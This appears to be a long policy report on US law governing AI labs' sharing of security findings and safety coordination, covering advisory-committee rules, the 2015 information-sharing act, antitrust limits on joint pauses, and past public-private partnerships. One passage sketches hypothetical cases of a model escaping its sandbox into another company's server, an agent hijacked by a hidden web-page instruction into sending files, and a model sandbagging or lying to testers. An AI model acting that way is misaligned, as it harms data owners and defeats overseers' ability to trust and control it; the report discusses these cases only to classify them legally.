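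The Federal Advisory Committee Act clearly would not cover the budget office's AI meeting in March 2026, because companies showed their products once and nobody asked them for a joint recommendation. It probably doesn't cover the September accord either, because the companies made promises about their own conduct. The Act would be more likely to apply if ONCD brought the same six companies back every month and asked them to recommend a single deadline for publishing software flaws, because that group would have a fixed membership and a specific purpose, and would be giving collective advice.

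ONCD could avoid the problem by asking each company separately and choosing a deadline itself, but it would lose much of the benefit of convening because the companies would not hear one another's objections or work out a compromise. Alternatively, the companies could agree among themselves on the deadline each will follow. FACA would not apply to such an agreement, although competition law might.

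### A council that could meet in private

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, ran into these limits soon after Congress created it. Private companies owned about 85 percent of critical infrastructure and were reluctant to discuss its weaknesses where the public might learn of them. In the notice that set up its *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), DHS complained that FACA required 15 days' notice even for a closed meeting. The department and its advisers thought relying on FACA's exceptions would invite lawsuits.

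Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary of homeland security exempt an advisory committee from FACA. DHS used this power to exempt a new council, CIPAC. In each sector, the owners and operators formed one council and the relevant government agencies formed another. The two councils met together as CIPAC, usually in private, to agree on advice.

Some oversight remained despite the exemption. According to CISA's answers, a compliance official attended every meeting, and agendas were posted online unless an emergency prevented it. Participants were not allowed to use what they learned in the meetings to win government contracts. Anyone could still request CIPAC's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), although officials could withhold trade secrets and some other material.

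In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished CIPAC. The same *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended DHS's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which had included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. DHS (2024) had exempted that board, like CIPAC, from FACA under section 871. Only the secretary of homeland security has this power, so ONCD and the Treasury cannot use it to exempt a council of their own.

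Nine days after the notice, trade associations for electricity, oil and gas companies sent Noem and the energy secretary a letter, published by GPA Midstream (2025), about the value of the exemption and possible alternatives. The oil and gas sector then stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). A former CISA employee writes in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that the sector councils could no longer give the government collective advice without triggering FACA, though several operational government-industry partnerships continued.

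This is good evidence that the exemption mattered to companies, but it doesn't show how much useful information the government missed. Most of the evidence also comes from people who wanted the council back.

### The replacement council

DHS announced a successor on 1 July 2026, more than 15 months later, under a new secretary, Markwayne Mullin. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) has councils for single sectors, industries, regions and problems that cut across sectors. The cross-sector councils could suit flaws found by AI, since one flaw in widely used software can affect hospitals and water companies on the same day. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years unless the secretary extends it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

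Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives. CISA's director now approves every member and can remove them. FDD thinks this could help CISA gather the right people quickly, but warns that companies share sensitive details more readily when they trust the selection process. The change also makes invitations less neutral, because a sector no longer has the final say over who represents it, though companies can still decline to attend.

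Accounts conflict on whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. FDD writes that it does, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that DHS dropped the liability protection that industry had valued most. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the sentence that grants the exemption from FACA, so that protection survives. The 2006 notice, however, gave CIPAC's members no immunity from lawsuits, and CISA's later answers mention none. Executives may have felt safer because the meetings were private, but their clearest protection from lawsuits over sharing threat information came from a different law.

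### What the 2015 Information Sharing Act protects

Before 2015, company lawyers worried that sharing details of an attack might break privacy or competition law, or expose their companies to lawsuits. Congress responded by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as long as they do so to protect computer systems or the data on them.

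One kind is a cyber threat indicator, which is information needed to describe or identify a threat. The definition's examples include signs that someone is probing a network, a method of getting past a security control, and a security vulnerability. The other kind is a defensive measure, such as a patch or a rule for blocking an attack. A measure that damages someone else's computers doesn't qualify.

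A company that follows the Act's rules gets several protections:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits against it for sharing or receiving the information.
- The government may not release what it receives under FOIA, and state open-records laws don't apply either.
- Sharing with the government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- Regulators may not use the information to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, although it may inform new rules on computer security.

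The Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, within limits.

In return, before sharing, the company must check for and remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. This duty is fairly light because it depends on what the company knows at the time. Federal agencies must follow their own privacy guidelines and may use the information only for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, such as preventing deaths and prosecuting certain crimes.

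To be protected from lawsuits, a company that shares security information with the federal government generally has to use the electronic process that DHS runs, with exceptions for follow-up conversations and for companies talking to their own regulators. An AI lab may lawfully report a flaw directly to the NSA or the Treasury, but it could lose that protection. The president can designate a second channel after certifying to Congress that it is needed, but it can't be at the Pentagon or the NSA. Since the Treasury leads the new clearinghouse, labs have good reason to ask which system receives their reports.

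The Act also bars agencies from requiring companies to share information or making a contract or grant depend on it. If a White House official told a lab to hand over its findings or lose its federal business, the demand would conflict with this provision as well as the First Amendment.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and since that ended it has extended the Act only for months at a time.

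| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress revived it until 30 September 2026 |
| Early September 2026 | Congress extended it until 11 December 2026 |

The first gap lasted six weeks and ended with the law that reopened the government after a shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The second lasted a long weekend. The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a law firm's analysis. That helped companies that had kept sharing information during the gaps, but they could not have counted on it in October 2025.

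The latest extension was one sentence in a stopgap spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 and gives the Defense Production Act the same new date. The Senate passed the bill on 8 August and the House on 1 September, by 370 votes to 48, and Trump signed it, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections* reports.

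On 8 December, three days before the Act was due to lapse again, House leaders introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

Few people in Washington seem to want the Act to expire. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to renew it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly called for a renewal lasting several years. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, a Republican and the outgoing chair of the Senate committee responsible for homeland security. The White House can bring the leaders of six AI companies together,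 but it has not been able to change his position. Paul insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He has long accused CISA of helping to censor Americans online, which was also the complaint in *Murthy*.

Sharing threat information doesn't become illegal when the Act lapses. Companies did it before 2015, and many disclosures break no law. But without the Act, a lawyer has to consider each disclosure under privacy law, competition law and the company's contracts. That takes time, and some companies will decide to wait. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that the short renewals make it hard for companies to plan around the Act even while it is in force.

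### Information about critical infrastructure

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, an older law with no expiry date, protects security information about critical infrastructure that someone voluntarily gives to DHS. To qualify, the information must be of a kind that is not normally public, and the sender must attach a statement asking for protection.

DHS may not then release the submission under FOIA. If the sender acted in good faith, no one, including the government, may use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the sender's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

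This law suits material that goes beyond a technical description of a flaw, such as a map of a power company's control network. It protects only what people send to the government, so messages between companies aren't covered. It also leaves the underlying facts unprotected, so someone suing the power company can still try to get the same map from the company itself.

### One flaw and three messages

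Suppose an AI lab is testing a copy of the software that a city's electric utility uses to control its substations. The lab's model finds a flaw that would let an outsider switch off the power. The lab reports the flaw to CISA, to the software's vendor, and to a rival lab.

| Recipient | Protection | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | The 2015 Act, if the lab uses the DHS process; the 2002 Act for details of the utility's network, if the lab asks for it | How the lab found the flaw |
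| The vendor | The 2015 Act | Any contract between the lab and the vendor |
| The rival lab | The 2015 Act, including its antitrust exemption | Anything beyond the flaw and its repair |

The message to CISA has the strongest protection. A journalist could not get it through FOIA, and a regulator could not use it to penalise the utility for its lawful activities. But the 2015 Act protects the sharing, not everything that came before it, so the lab could still face prosecution for computer crime if it had broken into the utility's live network to confirm the flaw. The Act permits a company to monitor someone else's system only with that party's written consent.

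The vendor can't sue the lab merely for reporting the flaw. The vendor also has to respect any lawful limit the lab places on sharing the information further. This gives an embargo some legal support, although the Act sets no penalty for breaking one. The Act does not require the vendor to write a patch. It leaves existing contracts in place, so if the lab signed a confidentiality agreement to get the software, it would need to read that agreement before telling anyone else about the flaw.

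That matters most for the third message. The rival lab may have a good reason to know about the flaw, perhaps because it can watch for customers who ask its own model to attack the same software. If so, the Act covers a description of the flaw and advice on blocking an attack. It would not cover a paragraph about how the first lab trained its model or when it plans to release the next one, so lawyers at both companies would want those subjects left out.

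The American Public Power Association points out that the Act treats publicly owned power companies as private entities, so the lab could warn the city's utility on the same terms as it could warn the vendor.

Protection also depends on when the lab shared the information. If the Act lapsed on 11 December, a message the lab sent on the 10th would stay protected, because the Act continues to cover earlier sharing. A message sent on the 14th would have no protection under it unless Congress later backdated a renewal, as it did in February. The 2002 Act would still cover anything the lab had properly submitted to DHS on either day.

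### AI-found flaws and model misbehavior

Congress wrote the 2015 Act with human attackers and analysts in mind, but its definitions depend on what the information describes, not who found it. A vulnerability still counts as one if a model discovers it, working attack code describes a method of exploiting a vulnerability, and a patch written by a model can be a defensive measure. The Act seems to need little rewriting for ordinary software flaws.

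Whether the Act covers false alarms is less certain. It covers "anomalous activity" that appears to indicate a vulnerability, which gives some room for honest mistakes. But a model can produce a confidently worded report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and a court might hold that such a report falls outside the Act because it describes no vulnerability. A lab that sends thousands of reports without human review faces more of this risk than one that checks them first.

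Reports about the behavior of AI models fit much less well. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. Three hypothetical reports show where the line probably falls:

- A model under test gets out of its restricted environment and enters another company's server. The method it used is very likely a threat indicator, because it defeated a security control.
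- A hidden instruction on a web page makes an AI agent send a customer's files to a stranger. This is probably covered too, since the weakness exposes data.
- A model deliberately does badly on a safety test, or lies to the people testing it. This may be the most worrying of the three, but if no one's system or data is at risk, the Act probably doesn't apply.

A trick that gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen probably falls outside as well, because the safeguard it defeats protects the public from the model's answers, not a computer system from intrusion. A lab could argue for a broader reading, but courts haven't tested that argument.

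Labs that want to exchange reports like these need confidentiality agreements, and the Act's protection from lawsuits and its antitrust exemption do not cover the exchange. The law therefore gives the least protection for sharing the information that labs already have the most commercial reason to withhold.

Giving such reports to the government carries a different risk, that someone will obtain them through a FOIA request. Executive Order 14409 promises confidentiality to developers who let agencies test their most capable models before release, but only Congress can create a new FOIA exemption for unclassified company records. If a report is neither classified nor covered by the 2002 or 2015 Acts, the lab will mostly depend on FOIA's existing exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The agency decides whether that exemption applies, and anyone whose request it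 refuses can challenge the decision in court.

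## Competition law and agreements among rival companies

If the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed on a common deadline for publishing software flaws, competition law would apply to their agreement, even if they made it at a meeting to which ONCD had invited them.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst cases as crimes. The department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also bring civil suits. Customers can sue for three times what they lost. If ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months because rival labs had agreed to hold back a better model, the loss would be $60 million and the award $180 million. The subscribers could collect the full award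 from any one of the labs.

### Sharing facts and limiting output

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, mainly those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, without considering any justification for them. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025) concludes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that testing one another's models and sharing incident reports would probably be legal under the rule of reason. A court could treat an agreement to pause development as a limit on output, however, and condemn it without considering its benefits.

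The antitrust risk of exchanging information depends largely on what the companies share. A rival can learn something about what a lab will charge or sell next month from a release date, but not from the location of a bug in PHP. The American Action Forum points to the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and allegedly sent back reports that helped them raise prices and reduce output.

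Joint safety work can turn into an agreement to limit output. In the 1950s the big American carmakers agreed to pool their research on pollution controls. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had also agreed not to install any new device until all of them were ready. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation. This may be the closest precedent for a safety pact among AI labs, although the carmakers allegedly delayed a safeguard, and the labs would be delaying the product that needs safeguards.

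Companies also cannot count on safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. That argument seems reasonable, but few general counsels would want their company to be the first to rely on it in court.

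### Why official encouragement is no defense

In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep its price from falling. Federal officials knew about the buying and, the companies said, had encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the companies' convictions anyway. Even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, the companies had not used the procedure Congress had set for getting immunity.

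An invitation can even help prove the agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same minimum ticket prices. No one proved that the distributors had discussed the request among themselves. The Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the chain had asked the others and each went along. A White House meeting creates the same kind of common knowledge, which helps companies coordinate but can also help a plaintiff prove that they agreed.

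Companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, because antitrust law does not apply to genuine petitioning. Labs would also not be conspiring if they all stopped work because a statute required it, as Felstead notes. Executive Order 14409 does not give them this defense, since it imposes no duties on labs.

A friendly Justice Department could decline to sue, but state attorneys general and customers could still do so. Customers generally have four years to sue and federal prosecutors have five to bring charges, so companies that relied on an administration's informal assurance might still face lawsuits or charges after it leaves office.

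### Protection for technical information

In a joint policy statement of April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity threat information, which is usually technical and unlikely to reveal prices or business plans. The agencies relied on advice the department had given in 2000 to a research institute for electric utilities that wanted its members to exchange security practices and known weaknesses. The department had no objection as long as the members exchanged only security information and left out prices and future plans.

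A company can follow the statement without filing anything. Its lawyers check that the exchange concerns threats, keep commercial subjects off the agenda and record what the participants shared. But the statement describes how two agencies analyse such cases, and it does not bind a court or prevent a customer from suing.

The antitrust clause of the 2015 Information Sharing Act gives companies stronger protection than the 2014 statement because it applies to customers' suits. It covers companies that share threat information or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. A separate provision keeps it illegal to fix prices, divide markets, organize boycotts, or exchange customer lists or information about "future competitive planning". If the Act lapses, companies would have to rely on the 2014 statement.

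### Asking the Justice Department first

A company unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes the plan in writing, supplies any documents the department requests, and waits for an answer before starting. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, that it might sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. It then publishes the request and its answer, so competitors and reporters can read about the plan.

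A favourable letter offers valuable but limited protection. The department can still decide later to bring a civil suit, although it says it has never prosecuted a company that disclosed everything when requesting a letter. The letter does not bind states or customers.

The process often takes months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the department promised answers within seven days. On 4 April 2020 it cleared five medical distributors to work with federal officials on getting protective equipment to hospitals. Those companies wanted to deliver more of a scarce product and promised not to use the arrangement to raise prices. A request from labs to supply less for a while would be much harder to approve.

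### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers what a letter cannot, a defense that works against everyone. The procedure is demanding:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated authority, finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defense.
2. That official becomes the sponsor, gets the attorney general's approval to consult companies, and develops the agreement at meetings that a federal official chairs and someone transcribes.
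3. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends Congress a copy.
4. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.

Companies that follow the approved terms then have a defense to federal and state antitrust claims. They must prove that they stayed within the terms, and they lose the defense if the other side shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law. An agreement lasts up to five years before it needs renewal. Activities under it are also exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so a section 708 agreement could give companies some of the protection they lost when DHS abolished CIPAC.

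The Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, which gives a sponsor a plausible basis for an agreement on AI and cyberattacks. Because the national cyber director is Senate-confirmed, the president could in principle delegate the power to sponsor agreements to ONCD. Section 708 would remain in force even if Congress let most of the Act lapse on 11 December.

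The pandemic showed how slow the procedure can be. Trump delegated the power to the health and homeland security secretaries on 27 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting in May, and its agreement on medical supplies took effect on 17 August. The first detailed plan under it, for protective equipment, followed in December. Meanwhile, the distributors had been working under their April letter. Section 708 therefore looks better suited to an arrangement that companies set up before an emergency than to one they need within a week.

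### What a new statute could do

Congress could build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a venture can also limit damages to customers' actual losses, which would be $60 million in the earlier example. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that have a time limit, a specific safety trigger and outside review.

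The 2015 Act's exemption is another possible template. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act that would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate risks from frontier models. The agencies could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition. The draft would help companies share a report that a model had cheated on a safety test, which the 2015 Act probably doesn't cover. It is less clear that a joint delay would count as "assistance".

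A law that required labs to stop at a defined danger threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because labs would no longer need to make agreements with each other. But Congress would have to choose the threshold and decide who measures whether a lab has reached it.

### Three agreements

| Route | Sharing a flaw | Adopting a common test | Jointly delaying a release |
|---|---|---|---|
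| 2014 statement | Low risk if the exchange stays technical | Little direct help | No help |
| 2015 Act | Exempt while the Act is in force | Exempts only threat information from the test | No help |
| Business review letter | Available but rarely needed | Good fit | Clearance unlikely |
| Section 708 | Too slow for one flaw | Possible | Strong defense, if the attorney general agrees |
| New statute | Could make protection permanent | Could cover findings about model behavior | Could require the delay or exempt it |

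Two labs that tell each other about a flaw in shared software face little risk under competition law. A common deadline for publishing flaws, such as one agreed at the meeting ONCD might call, is probably low-risk too, because it limits what the companies say about other people's software but leaves each free to sell what it likes. The risk would rise if they sold early access to information about flaws or used the deadline to disadvantage a competing security company.

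A common test needs more care because rivals can use it to keep others out. It can also help competition. If six labs run the same cyber test and publish their scores, customers can compare models more easily. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had used biased tests to deny its burner a seal of approval, and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed, treating the alleged conduct as illegal per se. Labs would reduce their legal risk by publishing the test criteria, using an independent tester and not agreeing to shun models that fail. They could also request a business review letter before starting.

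Some writers think uncertainty about antitrust law already holds such work back. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on the market. The Center draws on Felstead's March 2026 article in Lawfare, so both sources rest on the same inference. Antitrust worries may explain the limit, but the companies may also have been reluctant to show a competitor an unfinished product.

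An agreement to delay jointly is the hardest to defend, though the risk depends partly on its design. Felstead analyzes four versions of a pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If the labs sign a contract to pause whenever any lab's model fails a danger test, they risk per se condemnation. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are somewhat easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. If the law requires the pause, complying is lawful.

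In the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to share, a penalty made cooperation the better choice even when each lab had strong reasons to hold back. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more credible in the same way, but they would also be good evidence of an unlawful agreement. The labs could seek protection under section 708, but the attorney general would have to find in writing that nothing less restrictive would work.

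### The request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI development so that efforts to prevent harm would have time to catch up with the models' capabilities. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the essay, in which he asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

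The government would struggle to grant this waiver by announcement, because no official can waive the right of customers or states to sue under the Sherman Act. A reliable waiver would take a new statute or a section 708 agreement. Labs can already lawfully hold many safety discussions, and a waiver for discussions would not necessarily protect the agreement to slow down that the request was meant to support.

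Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that the companies did not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Three days later, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Altman's position is persuasive for shared research and testing but much less persuasive for an agreed delay.

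Officials were hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said as a personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which would go further than Amodei's "narrow waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request "a ruse". An administration this sceptical seems very unlikely to make the findings that section 708 requires for a joint slowdown.

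Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. A company can ask for a law or act alone without making an agreement with its rivals.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared. They say the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable.

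Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint traces the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to rivals substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for rules.

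Proving an agreement will be difficult. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than similar behavior by companies. Executives who praise an idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and the July statement asked governments to act, a request companies may lawfully make together. The subscribers could cite *Interstate Circuit*, in which accepting a shared invitation was enough to show an agreement, but the distributors in that case had carried out the plan. The subscribers would also have to show that they received worse models than competition would have produced.

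The court appears not to have ruled in the case by early December, but even a weak suit can make labs more cautious. The defendants' lawyers will now consider how a plaintiff might use every account of a joint meeting, including the regular ones promised in the White House accord.

### What antitrust experts recommend

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, and one wanted prompt answers.

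Their reasons differed. One respondent preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the labs had already shown they would not put safety first by themselves. Another warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies should not trade competition against other public goods, and favoured guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a statute. At least one would have accepted an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or a count, so the survey is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how many experts hold each view.

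The agencies may issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and on 23 February 2026 opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for the replacement to include safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

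Restoring the old guidelines would do little for the leading AI companies. Those guidelines protected collaborations with no more than 20 percent of a market, or research ventures with at least three independent rivals, and a pact among these companies would probably fail both tests. The agencies could issue new guidelines explaining when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but subscribers could still sue.

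## Standing cybersecurity partnerships and their record

In a standing partnership, companies deal with each other repeatedly, which can make sharing information worthwhile. Because the partnership has members, staff and a continuing task, someone notices when a member stops contributing, and someone is available to respond when a new problem arises.

US presidents and agencies have set up such bodies for telephone and computer networks since 1982, with very different members and legal backing.

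| Body | Who takes part | Authority behind it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications committee (NSTAC), 1982 | Up to 30 senior executives | Executive order; can only advise | Authorised until September 2027 |
| Year 2000 council, 1998 | Federal agencies, working with trade groups | Executive order, plus a temporary law on disclosure | Closed in 2000 |
| ISACs, from 1999 | Companies in one sector | A presidential directive that encouraged them | Operating, with less federal support |
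| NIST framework, 2014 | Anyone who wanted to help write it | Executive order, later a statute | In use, second version |
| Automated exchange, 2016 | Agencies, companies and ISACs | The 2015 Information Sharing Act | Dependent on short renewals of the Act |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, 2021 | CISA, other agencies, technology companies | A 2021 statute on joint planning | Short of staff |
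| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 | Officials and private experts | Executive order | Original members dismissed in 2025 |

### A telephone committee and its operations center

For decades the federal government could plan for a wartime telephone failure mainly by talking to one company, AT&T. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case, so the government would soon depend on several rivals. That September President Reagan created the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). A fact sheet from CISA (2024) lists the AT&T breakup first among four reasons for creating it. The White House's *Executive Order 12382* (1982) placed the committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The president appoints NSTAC's members, who meet four times a year.

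The committee's clearest result was the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, which Reagan established in 1984 on its recommendation, according to NSTAC's own history. Company and government staff work together at the center to restore service after disasters, and in 2000 it became the telecommunications industry's ISAC. A committee of executives had produced a body that worked every day, which is more than most advisory committees achieve, though phone companies might have found another way to coordinate without it.

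Since then NSTAC has mostly written reports. CISA's *NSTAC Celebrates Forty Years of Industry-Based Guidance and Service* (2023) credits its advice with making communications more secure, but an anniversary tribute is weak evidence. The committee did play a significant role in President Biden's cyber policy, according to Friedman's *Trump executive order renews efforts under national security advisory committee* (2025), which also notes its recent reports on subjects such as software assurance.

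Trump has extended NSTAC until 30 September 2027. CISA supports the committee through its Stakeholder Engagement Division, but Security Management's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* cites a report that the agency laid off almost all of that division's staff. NSTAC can therefore lose the people who organise its work even while it keeps its legal authority.

### The Year 2000 council

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900, and some would miscalculate or stop working. In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and chose John Koskinen, a former White House budget official, to chair it. Koskinen could press federal agencies, but he had no authority over the power companies, hospitals and food suppliers that also had systems to repair.

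The council reached companies through their trade associations. Press releases from the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (1999) announced roundtables with the food and pharmaceutical industries, commented on an American Hospital Association survey, and reported more than 100,000 calls to a public hotline by mid-April 1999. The council also published assessments of each sector's progress. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate because each depended on the others' repairs. For example, a hospital that had fixed its own computers still needed electricity. Agencies and other organisations widely used guides to assessment, testing and contingency planning from GAO, the audit office of Congress.

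Getting companies to disclose their progress was harder. A U.S. Senate account describes disclosure in March 1998 as disappointingly low, and some companies had not mentioned the problem at all. Lawyers worried that a statement such as "our pumps will work in January" could become evidence in a lawsuit if the pumps failed.

Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. In most lawsuits, opponents could no longer use a company's readiness disclosure against it to prove that its contents were true. Anyone suing over a false statement had to show that the company knew it was false and meant to mislead, or was reckless about the truth. The Act also gave companies a limited antitrust exemption for exchanging information about repairs. These protections covered statements made up to July 2001, so Congress could offer broad protection without changing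 the law permanently.

In November 1999, Dorobek reported in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999) that federal agencies had finished repairs on 99 percent of their mission-critical systems. The council's coordination center then worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. According to Nextgov/FCW's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), the council stayed on to watch for problems on 29 February, since some programs might not treat 2000 as a leap year, and then closed.

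Y2K caused few serious failures, but people still disagree about how much credit the repairs deserve. In *What Happened to Y2K?*, an interview published in January 2000, Koskinen argued that the calm reflected successful work and didn't mean the threat had been imaginary. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted". Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said the press had underreported failures abroad because many people were too embarrassed to discuss them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

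However, several countries that did far less to prepare also had few problems at the New Year. This suggests that some of the repairs were unnecessary, but it does not prove that American companies wasted their money. Some of those countries relied less on computers, and those that started late could copy repairs others had worked out.

The 99 percent figure is also poor evidence about convening, because the president could order federal agencies to make repairs. The evidence for private companies is thinner and comes mostly from surveys in which industries described their own progress. The council probably helped companies most by publishing each sector's progress, which gave slow companies a reason to catch up.

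### ISACs and the automated exchange

In May 1998 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to form an information sharing and analysis center and left its design to them. The directive described a single center, but industries preferred one for each sector, and financial companies opened the first in 1999.

A bank that suffers an attack can send the details to its ISAC, whose analysts remove the bank's name, compare the attack with others and warn the other members. This lets competitors learn from one another without revealing who was attacked. Many ISACs charge for membership, and companies that keep paying presumably think the warnings are worth the money. Their willingness to pay is little evidence of the benefit to the public, however, and fees can exclude small operators that need the most help.

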